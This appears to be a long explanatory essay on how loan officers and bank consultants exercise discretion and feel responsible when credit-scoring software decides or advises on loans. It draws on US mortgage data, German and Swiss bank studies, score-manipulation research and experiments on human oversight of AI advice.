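Not all of these refusals were matters of judgment. Sometimes the lender can't verify the applicant's income, or the appraisal comes in too low. Many lenders also impose overlays, which are their own standards, stricter than the system's, and some do this because they fear having to buy loans back. An underwriter who applies an overlay may have no more freedom than one who follows the software. The 24 approvals without a positive recommendation are clearer evidence of discretion, because an underwriter may, for instance, accept an applicant's explanation for a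 problem in her credit history.

Bhutta and colleagues examined whether lenders used this freedom to discriminate. Black applicants were 9 percentage points more likely than white applicants to be refused. The gap shrank to 4.3 points among applicants with the same recommendation, and to 2 points after the researchers also accounted for credit scores, debts, down payments and other details. A well-known study of the early 1990s found a comparable gap of about 8 points.

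The remaining 2-point gap may overstate discrimination. The lenders that were strictest with white applicants also tended to have the largest unexplained gaps, while the most lenient had almost none. This suggests that strict standards on things missing from the data, such as savings, explain some of the difference. Bhutta and colleagues still put the unexplained gaps for minority applicants at 1 to 2 points when the Journal of Finance published the study in 2025. Cutting out human contact did not seem to help either, since the gap for Black applicants was wider at online "fintech" lenders.

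Human contact may sometimes make up for a weakness in the software. Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, studied what happened when a major underwriting system lifted restrictions it had placed on some applicants because of poor data. Approvals rose with no noticeable effect on risk, and they rose more where applicants had little human contact. Perhaps staff elsewhere had already found ways to help the restricted applicants.

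### The loan officer as seller, collector and adviser

According to Bhutta and colleagues, a separate underwriting department, not the loan officer, makes the final credit decision on a mortgage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes loan officers as having a larger role in the decision, but its description covers all kinds of lending.

The loan officer is partly a salesperson, who suggests a loan program to the customer and may earn a commission if the loan goes through. She also helps the customer fill in the application and collects the pay stubs, tax returns and account statements that the underwriter will need. She can advise customers on how to get a positive recommendation. If Nadia applied today, the loan officer might suggest paying off her car first, which would cut Nadia's debt payments from 38% of her income to 30%.

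This work can affect the outcome. When lenders denied minority applicants at rates that the data couldn't explain, they often cited incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify, problems that a helpful loan officer might have fixed. Bhutta and colleagues also cite a 2022 study which found that minority applicants were more likely to complete an application and get a mortgage when they had a minority loan officer. Officers in such cases seem to have had some control over the result even though they had no authority over the decision.

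A loan officer can check a customer's credit score, ask about income and savings, and advise against applying before the software assesses the customer. Bhutta and colleagues compared credit checks with formal applications and found far fewer applications per check among people with low scores. This is consistent with lenders discouraging the riskiest customers, though some may have decided on their own not to apply. Lenders don't record a refusal when a customer follows advice not to apply, and the loan officer may be the only person who knows that she turned anyone away.

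## Bank staff who must deliver a loan decision they cannot change

US mortgage loan officers have some influence over a decision that another department makes. Consultants at a large German banking group decided consumer loans themselves until 2017, when software took over the decision. They still had to tell customers the result. *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) studies how the consultants adjusted.

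The group wanted to stay anonymous, so the researchers call it Main Finance. They call the software CleverLoan and its vendor AI Provider. Main Finance has about 900 institutions, more than 9,000 branches and roughly 135,000 employees. Between January and December 2019, the researchers interviewed 64 people: 39 loan consultants, 14 managers at Main Finance and 11 people at the vendor. They also attended meetings and read internal reports. The University of Passau's *When artificial intelligence puts the question of meaning to loan consultants* mentions interviews with 60 loan consultants, a figure that probably includes managers and the vendor's staff.

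The study examined professional identity, meaning how the consultants answered the questions "Who am I?" and "What do I do?" The interviewers asked how the work had changed and what the consultants had gained or lost. Responsibility came up mostly in passing, which may have made the consultants franker but also leaves gaps in what they said about it.

### The loan process before and after CleverLoan

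Main Finance automated because online banks were cheaper and faster, and because it had too few qualified consultants and too many front-desk staff. It also had high default rates, which it blamed on consultants' inconsistent personal judgments. AI Provider had first supplied a tool whose recommendations consultants could ignore. The 2017 version of CleverLoan removed that choice for loans of up to $100,000, most of them unsecured, and also set the terms.

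Strich and colleagues illustrate the change with a consultant, Sarah, and a customer she has known for years, who wants $80,000 to renovate his house. Under the old process, he explains his plans and she agrees to the loan. Two weeks later she checks his documents and notices that he sometimes overdraws his account and still owes money to another bank. She approves the loan anyway because of their relationship. He signs a week later and receives the money five days after that.

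Sarah types the applicant's details into CleverLoan, clicks a button and gets a rejection within minutes. According to the software's guideline for the conversation, his debts are too high and he should reapply after repaying them. He offers to pay a higher interest rate, but she has to refuse. If the software had approved the loan, he would have had the money the same day.

In the old process Sarah controlled the decision, felt it was hers and could explain it. But the example also casts doubt on her judgment, since she might have turned down a stranger with the same overdrafts. Strich and colleagues report that defaults fell and profitability rose after the bank introduced CleverLoan. They give no figures, but machine-underwritten loans also defaulted less in the American car-loan experiment.

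### Who knew the rules

Only a few managers and employees at the vendor, AI Provider, knew the rules CleverLoan used to make decisions. The vendor didn't share them with anyone at Main Finance, so Sarah's manager couldn't have explained the rejection either.

The rules also changed as the software learned from repayments. After large numbers of refugees reached Germany in 2015, the software detected that recent arrivals were more likely to default. CleverLoan then began to refuse anyone who had lived in Germany for less than six months. AI Provider's management board had to approve the new criterion before it took effect.

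So the people who decided to refuse these applicants sat on the board of a different company from the one the applicants had asked for a loan. The rule mainly affects immigrants, and a bank could well have to defend it. The consultant who delivered the refusal had no official way of knowing the rule existed.

### Experienced consultants

Before CleverLoan, the consultants who decided loans needed special training and long experience. Some thought of themselves as "creative artists" or "problem solvers", and one compared the job to being a mayor or a pastor. Now, one said, "I just enter the data", which anyone could do. Another felt that the board of management had come to value IT consultants more highly.

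In the study, a former chief executive of AI Provider described the consultants' feelings with the question "What is actually the sense of my being here?" The consultants' own complaints are similar but milder.

Since the consultants couldn't regain control of the loan decision, they put their effort into other parts of the job. CleverLoan was connected to SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, and alerted consultants when a customer applied for a loan elsewhere. They could then invite the customer in, look at what she owed and offer to combine her debts. They also used the time they saved to sell savings plans and other products, and deliberately played down the loan. Main Finance presumably liked both activities, which resemble the selling and advising that American mortgage loan officers do.

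They also insisted they were better than their new colleagues. One said the newcomers would be helpless if the system went offline or a customer had unusual needs.

Some experienced consultants altered the data. "You can outsmart the system," said one, who had done it for customers who seemed nice and perhaps, subconsciously, "to get back a certain capability". They had worked out which details mattered and which ones the software didn't check. For example, a consultant explained that changing how long a customer had lived in Germany from one year to two could turn a rejection into an approval. This consultant thought the software rejected anyone with less than a year in the country, but Strich and colleagues give the limit as six months. Either the rule had changed or the consultant was guessing.

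This is the clearest sign in the study that consultants still treated the outcome as theirs, because they took a risk for a particular customer. Their motives may not have been admirable, since favoring pleasant customers is one of the habits that Main Finance wanted to stamp out, and the study doesn't establish whether the consultants also gained from approvals. A consultant who changes the data regains some control, but the loan is recorded as the software's approval of a customer who met its criteria, and the consultant can't openly answer for the decision without admitting to a false entry.

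AI Provider noticed that consultants were changing data after rejections and introduced software to detect suspicious patterns. Its former chief executive said the company could see these changes, though some only corrected typing errors. The company tolerated some manipulation. It usually did nothing about a single consultant, but it responded to a cluster in one branch, and in severe cases it could contact the branch's management. Main Finance would bear any losses. The interviews can't show how common the practice was, but lending records offer statistical evidence on this.

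### Newly promoted consultants

CleverLoan also created a second group of consultants. Many had worked at the front desk or reception, welcoming customers and helping them fill in transfer forms. Others were new to the bank. After a short training course, they had the same job description and tasks as Sarah. A manager told the researchers that it didn't really matter whether a consultant had any expertise in lending.

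These consultants liked the system, particularly when customers objected to a refusal. One said that she could show the customer the rejection and that "I personally don't have to get involved in the discussion". Strich and colleagues call this responsibility transfer. Another newcomer said that because the system decides, "you can't actually make mistakes".

"Transfer" may be the wrong word, because the decision was never theirs. A consultant who says the system refused the loan is telling the truth, and it would be odd to expect her to feel guilty about it. But once she has shown the screen to a customer who objects, he has nobody to argue with, because the people who could defend the rule work for a company he has probably never heard of.

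A bank employee who cannot change a loan decision can still make mistakes that affect it. If she enters an applicant's income incorrectly, he may be refused a loan that he should have had. Strich and colleagues point out that staff without lending experience are also less able to notice when the software is wrong.

The newcomers had other ways of feeling competent. They followed the software's guideline and illustrations, and one hoped that customers would "at least have the feeling" of having received good advice. They could also ask AI Provider questions by live chat or video without their colleagues knowing they needed help.

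### Why one group felt threatened and the other relieved

Neither the experienced consultants nor the newcomers had any say over the loan, but the experienced consultants used to. The power to decide had made the job worth having for them and had set them apart from the front desk. The newcomers were able to get the job because it no longer included that power.

The groups probably also felt differently about arguing with customers. An experienced consultant who had made the decision could defend it with her own reasoning, but a newcomer had none to offer, so a long discussion could only expose how little she knew. A final decision by the software protected her from that.

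Fiedler told the University of Passau that the potential to influence things is one of the most fundamental human needs. The newcomers' satisfaction makes this less certain. People may mainly miss influence they once had, or the newcomers might start to want it after a few years of delivering refusals they disagreed with. The researchers interviewed people at only one point in time, so they couldn't tell which.

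The researchers noticed the split while analyzing the interviews, and they don't report how many of the 39 consultants fell on each side. The two groups also came from jobs with very different status, so experience may not be the only difference between them. The experienced consultants were describing the old process from memory and had reason to remember it fondly. The interviews would also have missed anyone who hated the new process enough to leave.

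The interviews took place at a single German banking group, and German labor law often prevents employers from dismissing staff or cutting their pay when technology takes over their tasks. Consultants with less protection might have worried more about their jobs than about their standing. The interviews also describe the system as it worked in 2019, and other banks may have given their staff more discretion.

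### Explaining a refusal

Sometimes neither group could explain a rejection. They might learn from the guideline that a customer's debts were too high, but not why the same debts were acceptable in someone else's case. One newcomer admitted, "I can't convincingly explain why it's not possible to grant a loan."

The experienced consultants believed they could do better because they were able to "take a closer look", but they hadn't seen the rules either. They could use their knowledge of lending to suggest a plausible reason, which might not be the real one. A wrong guess can leave the customer worse off than if the consultant had said she didn't know. Suppose a consultant tells a recent immigrant that his credit card debt was probably the problem. He pays it off over three months and applies again, but he is still one month short of the residence requirement.

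### Experiments that point the other way

Newer experiments suggest that working with AI can make people feel more responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 1,801 participants in total, who read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and did something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants or lending irresponsibly. The team was either two people or a person and an AI, and the story did not specify which member was at fault.

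In the first experiment, participants imagined themselves on the team and rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. Their average rating was 47.8 with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one. In the other three experiments, participants rated the human's responsibility 9 to 14 points higher when the teammate was an AI, whether they were judging themselves or someone else. They saw the AI as less autonomous, and so saw the human as the one who could have acted differently.

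That reasoning would excuse the CleverLoan consultants, because they couldn't act differently. The two studies may therefore be compatible. People may feel more responsible when they share a decision with software than when they share it with a human colleague, but less responsible when they only announce the software's decision. However, the experiments weren't preregistered, and imagining a lending scandal is very different from actually refusing someone a car loan.

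### Green, yellow and red cases

The German lenders that HIIG studied left more to human discretion than Main Finance did, but gave most of that discretion to specialists. The full German report, *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), draws on 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt advisers, lawyers and representatives of SCHUFA and the financial regulator.

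Applications for consumer loans of up to about €1 million get a green, yellow or red light. Management sets the rules for green and red lights. Front-desk advisers have no say in those rules or the results, and they rarely look up the score behind the light. Unclear cases get a yellow light and go to a risk analyst, who is free to ignore any recommendation the adviser adds. Someone at a higher level looks at a red case again only if the adviser spots exceptional circumstances or the customer expressly asks.

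René Stephan, who advises business customers at HypoVereinsbank, described such exceptions to Züger and colleagues. He once thought that parents on parental leave could not get a mortgage, until a caseworker told him that the situation made sense and that he should process it by hand. In another case, a man had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money would easily cover the gap, but the software treated him simply as having no income.

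Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) call this "special case handling" in *Crediting Humans*, the peer-reviewed English version, and regard it as a distinct role for people who work with automated systems. The adviser has to decide only whether the rule fits the applicant, not whether it is a good rule. In the mortgage case, though, Stephan also needed a caseworker who was willing to agree. Other advisers mentioned manual exceptions too, but the examples come from Stephan, and the study doesn't count how often exceptions happen.

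Discretion can also hurt a customer. Stephan described colleagues in the credit department who turned down a sound business because the bank had once had a default in the same sector.

One story in the German report suggests that a bank adviser felt strongly responsible despite having no power over a loan. A debt adviser recalled a client whose bank adviser had said, in effect, "I'm not really allowed to tell you this," and then urged the client to get debt counseling and find out about insolvency. The bank adviser had nothing to gain and was working against the employer's interests. The story is secondhand, and the debt adviser thought such cases were probably rare.

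The risk analysts had the most freedom. They typically made one or two decisions a day, had access to everything the bank knew about the applicant, and could apparently disregard the automated rating. A credit risk expert insisted that "it's humans who make the decision", which is a fair description of yellow cases, but for most green and red ones a person only carries out the result. According to Züger and colleagues, the EU's Court of Justice has held that a decision still counts as automated if a person merely accepts the system's recommendation.

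Stephan was among the employees unsure what kind of system they used, though he thought his bank's was probably AI. Not knowing makes a refusal harder to explain. Lenders varied in how much they told rejected applicants, but EU rules due to apply from November 2026 will entitle consumers to ask for an explanation. The type of software seems to matter less for ownership than whether staff can depart from its result. Only CleverLoan learned from data, yet a red light left Stephan and Sarah in much the same position unless he could arrange an exception.

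| Role | What they decide | Contact with the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| CleverLoan consultant | What advice to give and what else to sell | Yes |
| CleverLoan's vendor | The lending criteria | No |
| Front-desk adviser in the HIIG study | Whether to seek an exception, and what to recommend in yellow cases | Yes |
| Risk analyst in the HIIG study | Yellow cases | Little or none |
| Bank management in the HIIG study | The rules behind the lights | No |

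The risk analyst comes closest to owning a decision as Sarah once did. The analyst reads the file, makes up her own mind and can give her reasons. But she can do this only for the cases that reach her, and her time is expensive. An analyst who decides two cases a day gets through about 440 in 220 working days. If a bank received 20,000 applications a year, it would need three analysts if 5% came up yellow and ten if 20% did. Management therefore has a financial reason to set the rules so that few cases turn yellow, which leaves front-desk advisers with more refusals they can only pass on.

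## How loan officers adjust score inputs and override cutoffs

Staff who disagree with a score can change the information that goes into it, as some CleverLoan consultants did, or overrule the result. Luis, the car-loan applicant, scored four points below the bank's cutoff. If Helen, his loan officer, had the authority, she could override the cutoff and note that he had signed a contract for a better-paid job. The file would then show a failing score and an approval under her name. If the bank's score took income into account, she could instead enter his future salary as his current income and score him again. The file would then show an ordinary approval, with no record that she had used her own judgment.

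Altering a score's inputs or overriding a cutoff takes some effort, and people rarely make an effort over an outcome they consider none of their business. Loan officers who do either therefore seem to still treat the decision as theirs. But an officer might only want the commission, so the argument depends on why officers do these things. Lending records contain some useful clues about their motives.

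### Measuring overrides

A loan officer makes a low-side override by approving an applicant who scored below the cutoff, and a high-side override by refusing one who scored above it. FICO's guide *Model Management Best Practices* and the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, both use these terms.

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications and applies a cutoff of 640 (the numbers are invented).

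| Score | Applications | Approved | Refused | Defaults among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 or more | 7,000 | 6,650 | 350 (high-side overrides) | 200 (3%) |
| Below 640 | 3,000 | 300 (low-side overrides) | 2,700 | 18 (6%) |

Staff approved 10% of the applicants who scored below the cutoff and refused 5% of those who passed. The loans approved below the cutoff, called low-side overrides, defaulted at twice the rate of the other loans. Because these borrowers had worse scores, the higher rate doesn't by itself show that staff chose badly. If the scores of these 300 borrowers predicted 30 defaults, then 18 defaults would mean staff chose well, while 45 would mean they did worse than by picking at random from people with the same scores.

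The bank can't judge its high-side overrides this way, because it never lent to those 350 people. FICO suggests that lenders who refuse many such applicants approve a small portion of them to see how the loans perform. If the bank lent to 100 of the 350 and three defaulted, staff probably hadn't noticed anything the score missed.

An override rate also depends on its denominator. The 300 low-side overrides are 10% of failed applications but 4% of approved loans. The gap was wider in the US mortgage data that Bhutta and colleagues studied, at about 40% and less than 3% respectively.

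These figures don't include altered inputs. A bank that forbids overrides will report an override rate of zero, no matter how often its staff change the result by changing the data.

### Scoring the same loan again

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines 242,011 consumer loan applications that 5,634 loan officers handled at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The officer entered the customer's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically rejected anyone rated worse than the cutoff. The officer could then change the details and run the score again. Each run is called a scoring trial. Officers couldn't override an automatic rejection, but they could turn down an application that had passed.

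The bank's official systems kept only the last trial for each application. One risk management system had saved all 442,255 trials, but loan officers generally didn't know this, and the bank's own risk managers had rarely used it. This let the researchers see what officers did when they thought their earlier trials had not been saved.

Running a score twice isn't suspicious in itself, since an officer may be correcting a mistyped salary. Even customers with the best rating averaged about 1.5 trials. But it is hard to find an innocent explanation for how one officer handled a €4,000 application on May 4, 2009, when the cutoff was 11.

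| Time | Debts entered | Monthly income entered | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 p.m. | €23,000 | €1,900 | 12 | Rejected automatically |
| 4:14:28 p.m. | €23,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Rejected automatically |
| 4:15:00 p.m. | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Passed, but the officer rejected it |
| 4:15:31 p.m. | €19,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Rejected automatically |
| 4:16:23 p.m. | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Approved |

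The last four trials took less than two minutes. The officer's own rejection at 4:15 may have come from conscience, or it may have been part of a search for the smallest change that would work.

To find out whether this was a pattern, Berg and colleagues compared the number of trials before and after the bank tightened its cutoff from 14 to 11 on January 1, 2009, because of the financial crisis. A customer rated 12 would have passed in December but failed in January. The average number of trials for customers who started at 12 rose from 1.93 to 2.76. It hardly changed for customers rated 1 to 10, who passed under either rule, and mostly fell for those rated 15 or worse, who were now much further from the cutoff.

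About 16% of the applications that initially failed, roughly 5,600, had passed by the last trial. The improvement came from the part of the rating based on the income, costs, assets and debts that officers entered themselves. The parts based on the credit bureau's score and the customer's account history barely changed.

Officers had a financial reason to adjust score inputs. Their bonus, which could reach 25% of their salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. The average fee for a completed loan was about 20 times what an officer gained by improving a rating by one notch. The bank also kept the same sales targets after it tightened the cutoff, so officers had to meet them with fewer eligible customers.

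An officer might also have run extra trials at the new cutoff because it seemed unfair to refuse someone who would have qualified a month earlier, so the trials don't prove that officers acted for the money.

The default records give further evidence of what the officers knew. Among loans that ended up exactly at the old cutoff of 14, 12.2% of those with more than two trials defaulted within a year, compared with 7.1% of those with one or two trials. At the new cutoff of 11, the rates were 10.1% and 7.8%. Two notches inside the cutoff, where officers had no need to improve the rating, default rates were almost the same regardless of the number of trials.

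The customer's first rating helped predict default, but the change between the first and last ratings did not. If officers had been adding accurate information that the system had missed, the change should have helped predict default too. Defaults were higher when officers left little time between trials, and when they lowered the figures entered for a customer's debts or costs. Officers could lower those figures by leaving something out, whereas adding income required a document.

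So on the whole, these officers were not using better knowledge of their customers to correct the system. Some customers may still have benefited. Even in the group with the highest default rate, about 88% did not default within a year, and the bank would have rejected some of them if the officer had accepted the system's first result.

*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, found that manipulation was widespread and that low-performing officers did more of it toward the end of the year. It estimated that the officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

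### Officers who could use either method

The European bank's officers couldn't override a rejection, so nobody knows whether they would have preferred overriding to changing the data. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examined 10,568 ratings of small businesses from 2006 to 2013 at six Swiss banks that allowed both methods.

At these banks, loan officers answered seven questions about each client, including the quality of its management and the outlook for its industry. A model combined the answers with financial figures into a rating from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). Officers could override the rating if they filed a report explaining why. They overrode 18% of the ratings.

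About three-quarters of the ratings also needed approval from a credit officer, a colleague who could correct them. Loan officers proposed higher ratings when they knew a credit officer would review them, raising roughly one in five by a notch. Credit officers reversed about one in six of the loan officers' overrides, but they rarely corrected ratings that loan officers had raised by answering the seven questions generously.

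Experienced loan officers raised ratings mostly by adjusting the answers that go into the score, while less experienced ones relied more on overrides. Brown and colleagues conclude that experienced officers choose the method that credit officers are least likely to detect and reverse. Adjusting the answers also keeps an officer's disagreement off the record, because a flattering answer about management becomes part of the score and she doesn't have to sign a report explaining why the score is wrong. The data fit both explanations. Distinguishing between them would require a bank where credit officers were equally likely to reverse either kind of change.

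The Swiss loan officers did know something about their clients. At the two banks with default records, clients whom loan officers had upgraded defaulted less often than others with similar finances. Among financially weak clients whose ratings needed no approval, a one-notch upgrade was associated with a default rate about 4 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 12.5%. The credit officers' corrections did not predict default.

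The model did not use the seven answers for clients with finances this weak, so the upgrades must have been overrides with a reason on file. That may be why they were informative, since an officer who has to write down a reason may not override the model unless she has one. But the requirement wasn't strict, because the banks accepted reasons as vague as "bank-specific reasons".

### A slider for the credit limit

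In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 companies that sell goods on credit and decide how much each business customer may owe them. All used Credit2B, a service that predicts late payment with a neural network and recommends a credit limit for each customer. Staff could adjust the model's output without filing an explanation. Some users had told the researchers that they knew things the model didn't. One wrote, "I've developed a rapport with certain clients".

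On November 30, 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the companies a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half still saw only a fixed number. Neither group knew about the experiment.

Lending deviated from the recommendations by 18% more in the slider group than in the control group. The slider group made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, so it didn't lend more in total. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more in the slider group. The improvement came mainly from privately owned customers without social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little data.

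The slider group did worse on late payment with customers that many suppliers were competing for. Its sales orders rose much more than the control group's, so these companies may have accepted some late payers to win business, but the data don't show which customers placed the extra orders. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board. Two months is also a short time to judge lending.

The slider's effect on the paperwork matters more for ownership. Many of the companies required a Credit2B report before approving credit, and staff sometimes needed a senior manager's permission to depart from it. Moving the slider changed the report itself, so the new limit still satisfied the rule. Credit2B did not save the adjustment, so a manager who read the file later could easily have mistaken the new limit for the model's own.

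Staff in the slider group therefore had at least two possible reasons for using it. They may have wanted to act on what they knew, or they may have liked being able to disagree without asking or explaining. A follow-up experiment could give half of the users a slider that prints their name and the size of the adjustment on the report. If that half made much less use of the slider than the other half, anonymity was part of its appeal.

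### Loan officers who often overrule the AI

Loan officers at one small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, routinely approve loans against the AI's advice. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company let AI make all its lending decisions from 2021 to mid-2023. Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and the AI rejected so many of them that the company struggled to grow. The company then hired loan officers to make the final decisions.

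The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal. It also suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term, even when it recommends refusal. A loan officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the customer officer who handled the application, and makes the decision.

Chen and colleagues analyzed 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024, 60.9% of which the AI had recommended refusing. This percentage covers only approved loans, so it doesn't show how often officers overrode a recommendation to refuse. It is also weak evidence of the officers' independence, because the company had brought them in to approve more people.

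The officers set more generous terms than the AI recommended. They approved an average of 161,846 yuan instead of 126,947, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and gave borrowers about 25 months to repay instead of 17.

The researchers compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms. The officers' terms earned slightly less on average, 13,153 yuan against 13,377. They earned more on 52% of the loans, but some very bad results pulled the average down.

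These estimates are based on how each borrower repaid the loan she received, but she might have repaid a smaller, more expensive loan differently. When the AI recommended refusal, it still suggested loan terms, and the comparison uses those. It therefore doesn't test whether the company would have been better off refusing those borrowers, which is the main question about an override. The researchers also didn't see the applications that officers refused.

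An older study was more favorable to loan officers. Wang's *Should credit checks be automated?* used loans from 2010 to 2013 at another Chinese lender, where officers saw credit scores as well as the rest of the borrower's file. The average officer earned about $11 per loan and added just over $35 in profit compared with an algorithm that used only hard data, about 700 data points per borrower. The two lenders and methods differ too much to show that officers have become less useful, but to improve on a model with 20,000 variables, an officer has to know something those variables don't capture.

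A Chinese lender kept the comments its loan officers wrote when they approved loans. The officer's contribution to profit was higher by about 0.9% of the amount lent when a comment mentioned support from the borrower's family, such as a son willing to help with the interest. It was higher by about 0.6% when the comment explained a lawsuit.

Other circumstances made the officers' decisions worse. Their contribution was lower by about 1% of the amount lent when the borrower came from the officer's hometown, by 0.6% in the last working hour on Fridays, and by 0.7% when the officer was behind colleagues in approvals. The company displayed everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room.

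In July 2024 the company began to give equal weight to the number of loans officers approved and to defaults when evaluating them. In the second half of the year, the hometown and Friday effects were no longer statistically significant, and longer comments were more strongly associated with profit. But officers who were behind their colleagues still made worse decisions.

An officer might override the AI to approve one loan because the borrower's daughters have promised to help, and another because the officer is two approvals behind. Both would count as low-side overrides, and a table of override rates would not show the officer's reasons.

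### What these acts show about ownership

An officer who scores the same loan five times believes she can change the outcome. But if she tries numbers until one passes, she isn't using her judgment of the customer, and she avoids answering for the approval because it appears to be the system's decision. An override with a specific reason is better evidence of ownership, because the officer has made a judgment and given a reason her manager can dispute.

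Neither act shows her motive. She may have cared about the customer, wanted a bonus, or wanted to attribute her own decision to the system. Each motive would lead to somewhat different behavior.

| What to check | Care for the customer | Bonus | Keeping the system's name on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | People whose circumstances the score misses, even on small loans | Anyone near the cutoff, especially on large loans | No particular group |
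| When it happens | Whenever such a person applies | When the officer is behind on a target | No particular time |
| Which method, if the bank allows both | Whichever helps the customer | Whichever gets the loan through | Altered inputs |
| What reason is on file | A specific one | A vague one or none | None |
| What happens if the bonus ends | Little changes | It mostly stops | Little changes |
| How the loans perform | Better than the original score predicted, if the officer judges well | About as the original score predicted, or worse | No clear prediction |

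By these tests, the bonus explains much of what happened at the European bank. Officers ran about 12% more trials for a loan of €20,700 than for one of €10,000, and the larger loan paid them a larger fee. The year-end rush among low performers and the poor repayment record also fit this explanation. A few officers may have been helping people they believed in, but the averages don't show this.

Loan performance mostly shows how well officers judge customers, so it is a less reliable guide to their motives than it seems. An officer acting out of kindness can misjudge a customer, and one who wants a commission may still put forward clients she knows are creditworthy. The Swiss officers' pay or evaluations depended partly on how much they lent, yet the clients they upgraded were less likely to default.

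Officers may also use their discretion to protect a client from a sudden fall in its rating after one bad year. *Information or Insurance?*, by Brown, Schaller and colleagues, tests for this smoothing in 6,669 credit assessments at nine banks. An officer who smooths a rating may feel responsible for the client without believing that the new rating is wrong.

ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. So some officers who never override a score may have useful doubts that nobody has asked them to act on.

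Most of this evidence concerns approvals. Refusals of applicants above the cutoff would be better evidence that officers take responsibility for their rejections, because an officer who refuses such an applicant usually loses a fee and can't blame the system. The European bank's figures are weak evidence that these refusals happen. About 13% of applications ended below the cutoff and 70% received offers, so roughly 17% passed but received no offer. Some of those customers probably lost interest, but officers may have turned others down because they saw a problem.

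A loan officer who rejects an applicant scoring above the cutoff may have disliked the applicant's accent. FICO advises lenders to check whether these "high-side overrides" fall more heavily on some groups, and to record a more specific reason than "miscellaneous" for every override.

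## Experiments that test whether hiring and banking professionals act on their own judgment

Lending records rarely show whether a loan officer departed from a score because she had a better reason than her colleagues or because she had a bigger bonus at stake. In an experiment, researchers can give everyone similar applicants and the same pay, and vary only the advice. Most of these experiments in hiring and lending measure whether people follow the advice or how carefully they check it. They rarely measure whether people feel that the decisions are their own.

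### Twelve pairs of applicants

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) gives a full account of the European Commission experiment conducted in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. Of these participants, 44% had more than five years' experience, and 55% often used decision-support software at work.

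The applicants were 528 members of the public who had completed two tasks before the professionals chose between them. In the first, they spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for a job. In the second, they received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 units, and decided how much to repay. They repaid 108 units on average.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. HR staff chose whom to hire, and bankers chose whom to lend to. The screen showed the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. HR staff earned 4 units for each sum that one of their chosen applicants had solved, and that applicant received a wage of 100 units. Bankers earned whatever one of their chosen borrowers had repaid. On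 average, HR staff made €6.00 and bankers €4.40. The applicants were real people, and a rejection could slightly reduce their pay.

The researchers divided the professionals into three groups: 460 chose without help, 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the people using it that relying on its grades could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

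The advice had little influence on individual choices. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals picked the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. At that rate, a professional would agree with the AI on 6.6 of 12 pairs, compared with 6 by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Because they didn't, the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

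People who knew that their AI marked women down gave its advice about as much weight as people whose AI ignored gender.

The AI's advice shifted choices by only a few percentage points, but it did so in the same direction across thousands of choices, which was enough to change the overall pattern. No single professional could have noticed the shift in her own 12 choices. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favored women, although 51% of them had said they preferred male applicants. The preference for women disappeared in the group with the fair AI, and the group with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

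Before they began, the professionals stated which kinds of applicants they preferred, and these preferences predicted their choices equally well with and without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. In that sense the professionals acted on their own judgment, but that judgment was partly biased toward their own nationality, since Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians.

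### Judging on the employer's behalf

Thirteen of the professionals volunteered for interviews and small-group workshops afterward. They saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first.

Someone with this attitude may feel fully responsible for doing the job well and still consider an unfair criterion the company's responsibility. She expects to answer to her manager and hardly at all to the applicant. Jessie, the recruiter who worried about how a bad candidate would reflect on her, had a similar outlook.

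The volunteers thought they judged individual cases better than AI did. They were happy to let it analyze data but least willing to let it assess an applicant's softer qualities, and they doubted it could rate an interview. They also asked for more guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that without feedback they couldn't tell whether they or the AI had been right. The EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

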